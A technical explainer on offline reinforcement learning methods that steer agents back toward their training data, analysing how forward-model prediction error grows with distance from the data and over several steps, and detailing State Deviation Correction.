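# Model error when an offline reinforcement learning agent is steered back toward its training data

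## Offline training, unfamiliar states and the case for steering back

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making agent from a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try actions during training. It suits settings such as hospitals, roads and physical robots, where trial and error is too expensive or puts people at risk. Once deployed, the agent can still end up in situations that the record does not cover. Since about 2022, a small group of methods, usually called state correction, has tried to train agents to steer back from these situations to ones the record does cover. These methods predict where each action would lead, using a model trained on the same record. The model's errors therefore affect the correction in the situations where the record has the least data.

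For a walking robot, the *state* $s$ might consist of the joint angles, the joint velocities, and the height and tilt of the trunk. The *action* $a$ is the set of torques its motors apply. After each action, the robot arrives in a next state $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, which might grow with forward speed. Each step $(s, a, r, s')$ is a *transition*. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. A *value function* estimates the return that will follow a state, $V(s)$, or a state and a first action, $Q(s,a)$.

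*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline setting at length. The agent gets a static dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions and cannot collect more. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced those transitions, which could be a human operator, a hand-written controller, or a mixture of half-trained policies. The *dataset support* is the region of states, or of state-action pairs, that the transitions cover. If the robot's log shows only steady walking on a flat floor, upright postures lie inside the support and a trunk tipped thirty degrees to the left lies outside it. The aim is to do better than the behaviour policy, so the agent must act differently from it in some states.

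### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of tasks introduced by Fu, Nachum and colleagues. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers run the trained policy. The collection includes mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen and traffic control, but work on state correction mostly uses three simulated running robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal.

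Each running robot comes with several datasets, collected by different policies. An untrained policy produced the "random" data, and a partly trained policy produced the "medium" data. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while the medium policy was still learning, so it mixes data from many policies. "Medium-expert" combines equal parts expert and weaker behaviour.

D4RL reports results on a common scale:

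$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135. A policy that earns 5,000 therefore scores 42.5, and one point is worth about 124 units of return. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The meaning of "expert" depends on the task. For the running robots, it is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For the simple mazes, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for AntMaze, it is an estimate of the best possible result. An AntMaze episode earns 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the score tracks the success rate.

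The scale measures only return, so a policy that never leaves the support of the training data can score the same as one that often leaves it without losing return. The score also doesn't measure how accurate a dynamics model was.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Most research on offline reinforcement learning has concerned out-of-distribution (OOD) *actions*, which cause errors during training. Training fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $s'$ comes from the log but $a'$ comes from the policy being trained. If the log contains no action like $a'$ at that state, $Q(s',a')$ is a guess. Training also pushes the policy toward the actions with the highest estimated values, so it favours overestimates. An online agent would try the overestimated action and receive less reward than expected, but an offline agent never tries it, so the error feeds into later targets.

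Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah in which the return rose and then fell sharply as training continued. More data did not generally prevent the fall. The usual remedies keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, or lower the estimated values of actions missing from the log.

OOD *states* are a problem at deployment. Standard algorithms never evaluate the policy or the value function at states outside the data during training, so these states do not harm training, but the policy gets no guidance about them either. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes them as another kind of extrapolation error, which methods aimed at OOD actions do not address.

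*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the out-of-distribution state problem as the existence of a state with positive density under the learned policy in the test environment, $d^{\pi}(s) > 0$, but zero density in the dataset, $d_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = 0$. Read literally, this definition is too strict for a robot with continuous joint angles, which will almost never repeat a logged state exactly. In practice, being out of distribution is a matter of degree, and regions with very sparse data also count.

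Keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy limits how far the visited states can stray from the training data, but the guarantee is weak. If the two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much distributions differ), the corresponding bound for the visited states is of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, that multiplies $\epsilon$ by 10,000. Levine and colleagues call the bound very loose in practice, so the real drift may be far smaller. A tight constraint also means that if the behaviour policy is poor, the learned policy will be poor too.

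### How an agent leaves the data

Mao and colleagues list three ways an agent can reach an OOD state. One is by taking OOD actions. No constraint on the policy holds perfectly, and a combination of torques absent from the training data can put the robot in a posture that is also absent from it.

Chance can also lead an agent to unfamiliar states, through the starting state or the dynamics. Zhang, Shao and colleagues examine the starting states of HalfCheetah in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The simulator draws 17 random numbers, each between −0.1 and 0.1, while a D4RL dataset of a million transitions contains only about 1,000 starts. Cutting each of the 17 ranges in half gives 131,072 cells, and 1,000 starts can occupy fewer than one per cent of them. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because the ranges are small and a network may interpolate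 well within them. Random dynamics add to the problem because a familiar action in a familiar state can have a rare outcome that is missing from the dataset. D4RL is a poor test of this, since Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the things their benchmark does not explore in depth.

The remaining way for an agent to reach an unfamiliar state is an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a person shoving the robot. The standard D4RL evaluation contains no shoves, so researchers who want them have to add them.

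Once outside the support, the agent can drift further. A policy network outputs an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. For the tipped robot, that action is an extrapolation from upright walking. It may be simply the next stride, which may tip the robot further. A stable gait can absorb a small push by itself, but nothing in the training selected for that stability.

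A result on imitation learning suggests how quickly mistakes could accumulate when a learner leaves its training data. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every logged state and makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$ on similar states. Over $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If it could also get correct actions for the states it visits itself, the guarantee would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, ignoring constants, these come to 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes. The first guarantee grows with the square of $H$ because the learner may leave the data at any step and then keep making mistakes until the end. Levine and colleagues present the result as a warning. It describes a worst case and concerns imitation, not offline reinforcement learning as such.

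Constraining an agent's actions makes it less likely to leave the training data but doesn't help it recover once it has left. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) points out that offline reinforcement learning gives robots no mechanism for recovering from an unseen starting state or an external push. State correction is meant to provide one.

### Dynamics models and the four-step recipe

To train a recovery without using the real robot, a method needs a substitute for the real physics. A *forward dynamics model* $M$ takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared distance between $M(s,a)$ and the logged next state $s'$. An *inverse dynamics model* $I(a|s,s')$ takes two states and predicts which action leads from one to the other.

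A forward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If a robot steps on loose gravel, for example, its foot sometimes slips and sometimes holds, and no amount of data will remove that randomness. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more transitions from the same region would reduce it. Zhang and colleagues try to capture both with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state, and the variance represents the randomness of the environment. The spread between the networks, or *ensemble disagreement*, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for state correction because a recovery by definition starts where data are scarce.

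The usual recipe for state correction has four steps:

1. Take a logged state $s$ and add a little random noise. The result, $\hat{s} = s + \beta\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution and $\beta$ a small constant, is a *perturbed state* that stands in for an OOD state.
2. Feed $\hat{s}$ to the policy, which outputs an action $\hat{a}$.
3. Feed $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{a}$ to the forward model, which predicts the next state, $\hat{s}' = M(\hat{s}, \hat{a})$.
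4. Penalise the distance between $\hat{s}'$ and a *recovery target* $g(s)$, for example a state that could plausibly follow $s$ in the log, and adjust the policy to shrink that distance.

In symbols, the policy receives an extra term to minimise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}}\left[\,\text{dist}\big(M(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s})),\; g(s)\big)\right],$$

next to the ordinary aim of choosing actions with high value. For the robot, the log supplies an upright posture and the noise tips it slightly. The policy proposes torques, the model predicts the resulting posture, and the penalty is large if that posture is still far from anything that would normally come next.

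State Deviation Correction (SDC), by Zhang and colleagues, and SCAS, by Mao and colleagues, both follow this outline but with different targets. Out-of-sample Situation Recovery (OSR), from Jiang, Yao and Tan's *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), instead uses an inverse model to guide the choice of action directly. According to *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the motive is to avoid explicitly predicting consequences when the state has many dimensions.

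### What the data cannot check

The forward model learned from pairs $(s,a)$ in the dataset, but step 3 queries it at $(\hat{s}, \pi(\hat{s}))$. Random noise produced $\hat{s}$, and the action comes from a policy that is still changing. The dataset generally contains no transition from that state-action pair, so it has no true next state to compare with the prediction.

Write $T(\hat{s},\hat{a})$ for the state that the real system would reach, ignoring randomness for simplicity. Training shrinks the distance from the *predicted* state to the target. What matters at deployment is the distance from the *true* state to the target, and the triangle inequality relates the two:

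$$\|T(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - g(s)\| \;\le\; \|M(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - g(s)\| \;+\; \|T(\hat{s},\hat{a}) - M(\hat{s},\hat{a})\|.$$

The last term is the *model error*. The penalty does not reduce it, and it cannot be measured directly from the data. The penalty can reach zero in training while the real robot, given the same torques, keeps falling.

A test set held out from the log doesn't measure the model's error in unfamiliar states, because its transitions come from the same behaviour policy and cover the same region as the training data. A low test error shows that the model is accurate inside that region, but the model may still be wrong a little way outside it. For example, a model that has learned how hip torque moves an upright trunk may mispredict how it moves a tipped one.

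Optimisation can make this worse. Levine and colleagues describe *model exploitation*, in which a policy trained to earn high return under a learned model tends to find states and actions where the model's errors raise its predicted return. Their concern is predicted reward, but a distance penalty should have a similar effect. Among the actions available at $\hat{s}$, training favours those that the model predicts will reach the target, and some of those predictions may be wrong. Unlike an online agent, an offline agent cannot discover such an error by trying the action once.

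The model's error may still be small. The noise is small, so perturbed states are close to logged ones, and where the physics is smooth a model may extrapolate a short distance quite well. Zhang and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both point out that their methods predict only one step ahead, which avoids the build-up of error over a long simulated trajectory. That is a fair argument for predicting one step rather than many, but a weaker one for the accuracy of a single step from an unfamiliar state. Small noise also covers only small deviations. A hard shove can put the robot well beyond the perturbed states used in training, where the policy and the model are both extrapolating.

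## How prediction error grows with distance from the data and with steps

Even a single prediction from a dynamics model can be inaccurate if the input is far from anything in the log. Error can also grow when the model predicts several steps ahead, because each predicted state becomes the next input and carries earlier errors forward. State correction usually predicts a single step, so distance from the data matters more than the number of steps.

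### One step, away from the data

Take a logged pair $x = (s,a)$ at which the model's prediction is within $e$ of the true next state. The policy now queries the model at another pair, $\hat{x} = (\hat{s},\hat{a})$, a distance $d$ away. Bounding the error there requires some limit on how quickly the outcomes change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* $K$ if moving its input by $d$ never moves its output by more than $Kd$. Let the true dynamics $T$ have constant $K$ and the model $M$ have constant $K'$. Going from the true outcome to the predicted one by way of the logged pair gives

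$$\|T(\hat{x}) - M(\hat{x})\| \le \underbrace{\|T(\hat{x}) - T(x)\|}_{\le\, Kd} + \underbrace{\|T(x) - M(x)\|}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{\|M(x) - M(\hat{x})\|}_{\le\, K'd},$$

so the error at distance $d$ is at most $e + (K + K')d$. *CCIL* (2023), a method for generating corrective examples in imitation learning, relies on the same assumptions but keeps the logged action, so that $d$ measures only the change of state. In state correction the policy usually changes the action too, and $d$ has to cover both.

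With $e = 0.01$, $K = K' = 1.2$ and $d = 0.1$, the bound is $0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25$, which is 25 times the error at the logged pair.

That figure is a ceiling, and the actual error may be far lower. The error reaches it only if the model's predictions and the truth move in opposite directions as fast as the constants allow. A model that fits its data reasonably well usually predicts movement in roughly the right direction. If the difference $T - M$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the ceiling becomes $e + Ld$, where $L$ can lie anywhere between 0 and $K + K'$. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) and *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) both use this tighter version. In a small example from the latter, a linear model has $L = 0.1919$, which lowers the ceiling at $d = 0.1$ from 0.25 to about 0.03. However, $L$ depends on the true dynamics away from the log, which cannot be determined from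 the data.

Prediction error follows distance from the data only loosely. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on D4RL data for Hopper and HalfCheetah and ran policies inside them. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to get the true next state, and measured how far each pair lay from its nearest neighbour in the dataset. Over 30,000 imagined trajectories, the median error and the median distance both rose with the number of steps on nearly every dataset. Within single trajectories, however, errors came in spikes, and the predictions could recover afterwards. In one Hopper trajectory, the predictions were wrong during a stretch close to the data and accurate during another far from it.

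Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar replay in *SUMO*. Across six datasets, the rank correlation between the true error and the distance to the nearest logged state-action pair averaged 0.63, where 1 would mean that both rank the predictions in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the distance also included the predicted next state, perhaps because bad predictions tend to be implausible states.

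### Where extrapolation works and where it breaks

Models tend to predict smooth physics more accurately, especially if their structure suits it. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) compared four kinds of *world model*, or learned dynamics model, over 90 predicted steps. One of them, MoSim, learns rates of change, like those in an equation of motion. On a rotating rigid body, its mean squared error was about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, against 0.0012 for the next best model. On the Atari game Pong, where the state can change abruptly, MoSim was the worst of the four, with an error of 2,684 against 333 for the best. The comparison covers long predictions rather than distance from the data, but a suitable structure should help with both.

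Prediction is harder near contact. A foot one millimetre above the floor and a foot touching it are nearly the same state, but their next velocities can differ sharply. $K$ is very large at that boundary, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A smooth network also tends to blur the jump in velocity.

The training data can bias what a model predicts after contact. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared video models of robot manipulation on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. Models trained on different mixtures of data predicted successful interactions about equally well. On missed grasps, slips and collisions, the baseline models often reverted to behaviour common in their training data, most often by showing the robot succeeding when it had failed. A model trained mostly on steady walking could likewise predict that a stumble ends in a normal stride. This error would be particularly bad in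 state correction, because the penalty would favour the action that caused the stumble.

Learned models can sometimes predict motion that involves contact. In *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025), a single model handled a double pendulum that swung freely, slid along the ground or collided with it, with the ground in seven different positions. The joint state alone is often not enough to predict when contact will happen, so information about the surroundings matters. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that single-step predictors drifted when they ignored contact, and that conditioning on contact cues kept predictions closer to the real motion.

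Saturation causes a different kind of failure. Suppose a motor cannot produce more than 40 newton-metres of torque and the log contains commands only up to 30. Within that range, acceleration may rise steadily with the command, and a model can learn the relationship almost perfectly. For a command of 60, the model may predict twice the acceleration logged at 30, although the motor still produces only 40 newton-metres. The error comes entirely from the model extending the slope past 40, where the true response is flat.

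A change in physical conditions can also mislead a model without looking unusual at first. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the floor friction under a simulated walker across 13 values. They used DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the walker's reward dropped from about 650 to about 200. They also measured how much each movement departed from continuing at the same velocity. This departure grew on slippery floors in the simulator but stayed flat in the imagined trajectories. The result covers only one robot and one family of models, and the model had only five observations, less than one stride, which may not have been enough to reveal the friction. A real robot that steps onto ice faces much the same problem.

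### Several steps in a row

Now let the real system and the model start from the same state and apply the same actions $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ Write $s_h$ for the true state after $h$ steps, $\tilde{s}_h$ for the predicted one, and $E_h$ for the distance between them. Assume for the moment that the model's one-step error is at most $e$ wherever the prediction goes. Then

$$E_{h+1} \le \underbrace{\|M(\tilde{s}_h,a_h) - T(\tilde{s}_h,a_h)\|}_{\text{new error, at most } e} + \underbrace{\|T(\tilde{s}_h,a_h) - T(s_h,a_h)\|}_{\text{old error, at most } K E_h} \le e + K E_h.$$

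Starting from $E_0 = 0$, the ceiling is $e$ after one step, $e + Ke$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + K + \cdots + K^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1},$$

or simply $He$ if $K = 1$. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this form, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. For $e = 0.01$ the ceilings are:

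| Lipschitz constant $K$ | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.87 |

If the state variables typically have values around 1, an error of 1.87 makes the prediction useless. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a further term, $K^H E_0$, for error in the starting state. At $K = 1.2$, a sensor error of 0.01 at the start could add another 0.38 after 20 steps.

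*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that $K > 1$ is normal in chaotic systems and in manipulation with a lot of contact. It proposes predicting the state many steps ahead without predicting the states in between. This keeps errors from feeding into later predictions, but the long-range prediction can be harder to learn as the horizon grows.

As with distance, these are upper bounds. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) derives an exact formula for the accumulated error in a linear setting. Each one-step error passes through all the later steps, which may enlarge it, shrink it, or change its direction so that it partly cancels another error, so the total need not rise with every step.

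### When the two effects combine

The calculation assumed that the same $e$ holds at every predicted state, which held-out data cannot establish away from the log. From the second step on, the model's input is a state that the model itself produced. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which studies quadrotors, points out that accumulated error has already shifted this input away from the true trajectory. If the shift also takes it away from the data, the one-step error grows as well. Putting the first bound into the second gives

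$$E_{h+1} \le K E_h + e + (K + K')\,d_h,$$

where $d_h$ is the distance from the model's input at step $h$ to the nearest logged pair. A larger error can push the next input further out, which raises $d_h$ and allows a still larger error. Nothing guarantees that this happens, since a wrong prediction can also land back among the logged states.

Suppose $d_h$ stays at 0.1 and both constants are still 1.2. The ceiling on each new error is then 0.25 instead of 0.01, and the total ceiling reaches 1.86 after five steps. Near the data, the total ceiling took 20 steps to reach that value.

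In a different derivation, *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) measures the one-step error only along the true trajectory and uses the model's own constant, $K'$, to describe how earlier errors grow, so the model need not be accurate at the states it wrongly predicts. But $K'$ still has to hold between the true and predicted states, and after a hard shove the true trajectory itself begins outside the data.

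*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports large prediction errors when a robot started from perturbed states. Feeding real observations back into the model during the run cut the mean error by 65 to 76 per cent on three tasks, without retraining.

### Which systems compound errors most

The main controlled study of compounding is a few years old. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied one property at a time in a simple artificial system, with three state variables and one action:

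$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t,$$

where $\omega_t$ is random noise. They set all the eigenvalues of the matrix $A$, also called the system's *poles*, to a chosen number $\rho$. Below 1 in absolute value, disturbances eventually die out. Above 1, they grow. For each setting the researchers trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others.

The system's stability had the largest effect on how prediction error grew. As $\rho$ approached 1, predictions deteriorated quickly, and for unstable systems the error grew too fast to plot. In clearly stable systems, the error soon leveled off. More noise lowered the best accuracy a model could reach but did not make its predictions diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on how fast errors compounded when the researchers controlled the size of $A$. Otherwise, errors grew rapidly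 with dimension because each variable in the new state was a sum over more variables from the old one.

The levelling-off shows how pessimistic the Lipschitz formula can be. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.5, so the system is stable, but a single step can stretch a disturbance by a factor of about 1.21. With $K = 1.21$ and $e = 0.01$, the formula gives an error bound of about 2 after 20 steps. Computing the powers of $A$ shows that the accumulated error never exceeds about 0.053, because every disturbance shrinks after the first few steps. The bound is loose because the formula applies the worst single-step stretch at every step, which cannot happen in this system.

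The experiment is limited evidence about learned models, partly because Lambert and colleagues drew a new random $B$ for each trajectory, so no model could learn the effect of the actions. With $B$ set to zero, the error fell roughly a hundredfold. The random $B$ may partly explain why a plain linear model, and even one that always predicted zero, did about as well as the neural networks on this system. On the simulated robots, the models ranked differently from task to task. The error usually levelled off after the predictions had already become useless for control.

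The study also included real robots, among them a quadrotor whose data came mostly from flights of one to five seconds that ended in failure. Models trained on data recorded at a lower frequency predicted more accurately, even though each of their steps covered more time.

Later work mostly fits the finding about stability. In Li and colleagues' 2025 comparison, prediction error on a spinning object fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. But their results also suggest that the choice of model may not be secondary. MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially with the horizon, while the other three models' errors differed less between short and long horizons. Li and colleagues suggest that MoSim's error grows this way because it computes each state only from the previous one.

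How fast error grows also depends on the form of the input. *ContactWorld* (2026) measured error growth over six predicted steps in manipulation tasks that involve contact. Errors grew considerably more slowly for models that received point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space) than for models that received images. Touch sensors reduced the ratio of final to initial error for every type of visual input. But slow error growth alone isn't enough for good control, since the model with the slowest growth did not produce the best plans.

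According to *DreamFAR* (2026), predicting even tens of seconds ahead in contact-heavy manipulation still often leads to catastrophic accumulated error. Its model accumulates less visual error than earlier models trained on the same robot data.

### When the policy learns from a wrong model

So far the actions have been given, but in reinforcement learning the policy chooses them, and it may have learned to do so inside the faulty model. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) discusses this as the problem of *out-of-trajectory* world models, which fail in regions the behaviour policy rarely or never visited.

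In one example, the behaviour policy almost always takes an action that eventually leads to a region with a reward of 1 per step. Another action leads to a region where every reward is negative. Because the policy almost never takes that action, errors in the bad region add very little to the model's training loss, and the model can wrongly assign a reward of 20 to a state there. A policy that is optimal in the model would then go directly to that state.

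Delgrange and colleagues prove that the return in the model stays close to the return in reality if the model's loss on the behaviour policy's data is small and the new policy stays near the old one. The new policy's probability for any action, divided by the old policy's, must stay below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, no action's probability can rise by more than about 1 per cent. The theorem also requires the model's Lipschitz constant under the new policy to be below $1/\gamma$, which rules out the value of 1.2 used above. They developed the theorem for online training, where an agent can take many small steps and collect new data after each. It is of little use to an offline agent that needs a recovery action the behaviour policy hardly ever took.

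Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested what happens to the model and the policy together. They used DreamerV3 on 31 tasks covering locomotion, manipulation and simple games, with about 2,000 runs in total. The study compared three agents:

- The *Active* agent trained online, collecting its own data over a million environment steps.
- The *Passive* agent trained offline on everything the Active agent had collected, sampling from the full set from the start.
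- The *Tandem* agent trained offline on exactly the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order, but started from different random network weights.

The Tandem agent makes this a sharp test because it received the same data as the Active agent, in the same order. In ordinary supervised learning, a different random initialization usually makes little difference, but the Tandem agents generally did worse than the Active ones. The Passive agents also did worse on many tasks, though on some they learned faster at first because they had good trajectories from the beginning.

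In a maze task, the agent had to move a ball from one corner to the opposite one, and only the Active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted how often each place along the final agents' paths appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. The offline agents had ended up in places the data barely covered, where the world model's loss was high. In one such place, the model's reconstruction showed the ball near the goal when it was far away.

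Chen and colleagues describe a "catastrophic cycle". In a novel state, DreamerV3's world model produces a poor internal summary of the situation. The policy acts on that summary, so it chooses a poor action, which can lead to another novel state. The cycle lasts until the episode ends or the agent happens to return to familiar states. Returning did not help the offline agents in the maze. They had started moving in the wrong direction while still in familiar places with low model loss, because their policies had trained on faulty imagined trajectories.

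To separate the two causes, the researchers gave some Tandem agents an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. The gap nearly disappeared on the Hopper Hop task but remained large on a quadruped task. Differences in the policy can therefore cause failure even when the offline agent has the same model as a successful online agent.

Passive agents did even worse, and their model loss rose, when they trained only on the second half of the Active agent's data. That half was mostly expert behaviour, which covers only a narrow range of states. Data from an agent rewarded for exploring generally helped, but on harder tasks pure exploration supplied too little relevant experience, and a mixture of exploration and task reward worked better.

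Letting the Passive agent collect a little data of its own helped most. Adding 10 per cent more data at regular intervals brought its performance back to roughly the Active agent's level. An adaptive version collected data only when the model's loss on new trajectories exceeded 1.35 times its loss on stored ones. It needed 5.67 per cent more data on average, ranging from none on two tasks to about 20 per cent on another. Adding only 1 per cent at fixed intervals was sometimes worse than adding none. A strictly offline agent cannot use this remedy, and even the adaptive version needs regular test runs in the environment to decide when to collect data.

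These results apply only partly to state correction. DreamerV3 was designed for online use, and these agents lacked the safeguards that offline methods normally add. Its policy also depends on the world model at deployment, whereas SDC and SCAS use their forward models to train a policy that then acts on the observed state. With an inaccurate forward model, such a policy can still learn the wrong recovery actions, but the model cannot distort its input at deployment. The loss that Chen and colleagues tracked is an imperfect measure of dynamics error, because it also covers rewards, observations and whether the episode continues. In the game Freeway, a Passive agent played badly despite a low loss, possibly because each collision returned it to a familiar starting position.

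## Correcting through a forward model

State Deviation Correction (SDC) and SCAS both train the policy on a forward model's predictions from perturbed states. They differ mainly in what they compare those predictions with.

### State Deviation Correction

Zhang and colleagues train a forward model in the same loop as a generator of plausible next states, a policy and two Q-functions, using the same batches of logged transitions for all of them.

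Each member $i$ of the forward model's ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward,

$$p_i(s', r \mid s,a) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i(s,a),\, \Sigma_i(s,a)\big),$$

where the covariance $\Sigma_i$ is diagonal. A diagonal covariance treats the randomness in each state variable as independent. If a slipping foot lowers the trunk and tilts it at the same time, the model can still produce a sample with the height from a slip and the tilt from a firm step.

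The generator, $U(s'|s)$, supplies the recovery target. It is a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses a logged pair $(s,s')$ into a short random code, and a decoder reconstructs $s'$ from $s$ and the code. After training, the decoder can turn a fresh random code into a plausible successor of $s$. The generator takes no action as input, so it learns the mixture of outcomes that the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ produced:

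$$U(s'|s) \approx \int T(s'|s,a)\, \pi_\beta(a|s)\, da,$$

where $T(s'|s,a)$ is the true probability of reaching $s'$. For an upright robot, it produces the postures that usually came next in the log, whatever torques led to them.

The generator receives the logged state $s$, not the perturbed state $\hat{s}$. The tipped robot therefore has one step to reach a posture that would normally follow the upright one, which is reasonable only if the noise is small.

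SDC then draws four states $x_i$ from the forward model and four states $y_j$ from the generator, and compares the two sets by their *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). With $n = m = 4$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}).$$

The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2w^2)$ is near 1 when two states are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. The width $w$ determines what counts as close. The outer terms measure how tightly each set clusters, and the middle term measures how much the sets overlap. The whole expression is zero when the two sets are identical.

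Matching a whole distribution is stricter than reaching some state in it. Suppose the generator produces two samples with the left foot forward and two with the right, and these postures are far apart relative to $w$. If the policy's action always leads to the left-foot posture, the three terms are 1, −1 and 0.5, so the squared discrepancy is 0.5 even though every predicted posture matches one that the generator produced. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* objects to SDC because such strict matching can rule out better behaviour that would also have stayed within the data.

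The Gaussian kernel also limits how strongly the penalty can pull on a distant prediction. With one sample in each set, the squared discrepancy is $2 - 2k(x,y)$, which levels off at 2 as the distance grows. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to follow recorded motions, analyses a reward with the same shape. In the notation here, the slope peaks at a distance of $w$ and falls to 3.5 per cent of that peak when the squared distance reaches $10w^2$. HalfCheetah has 17 state variables, so a prediction that misses by $w$ in every variable has a squared distance of $17w^2$, where there is almost no pull. A wider kernel would pull on more distant predictions but distinguish less sharply between nearby states.

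### The constraint and the Q-functions

SDC uses the discrepancy as a constraint on the policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{MMD}\big(M(\hat{s},\pi(\hat{s})),\,U(s)\big)\big] \le \eta,$$

where $\eta = 0.05$. The limit applies to the average over logged states, so individual states can exceed it by a lot. A discrepancy of 1 at one state in twenty and 0 at the rest would satisfy it exactly.

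To train by gradient descent, the method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$L_\pi = -\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{MMD}] - \eta\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average predicted discrepancy is above $\eta$ and falls while it is below. If the forward model predicts that unfamiliar actions lead closer to the target than they really do, the constraint appears satisfied, $\lambda$ shrinks, and training goes back to maximizing value while the true next states still miss the target. If the model instead predicts that they lead farther from the target than they do, $\lambda$ can keep growing until the correction outweighs the reward.

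During this update, the forward model's parameters stay fixed and no gradient passes through the generator, so the policy can reduce the penalty only by changing its actions.

The Q-functions learn by *conservative Q-learning*, an existing remedy for out-of-distribution actions. Their loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

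Minimising the first two terms lowers the estimated value of the policy's actions and raises that of the logged actions. The last term is the usual fit to $\mathcal{T}Q$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. SDC uses the lower of two value estimates to compute this target.

All three terms and the value term in the policy's loss use logged states, so only the MMD penalty directly trains the policy at perturbed states. What the policy learns about value at $s$ can still affect its actions at $\hat{s}$, because the same network chooses both. But there is no separate estimate of reward at $\hat{s}$ that could be used to detect when the forward model has misjudged a recovery.

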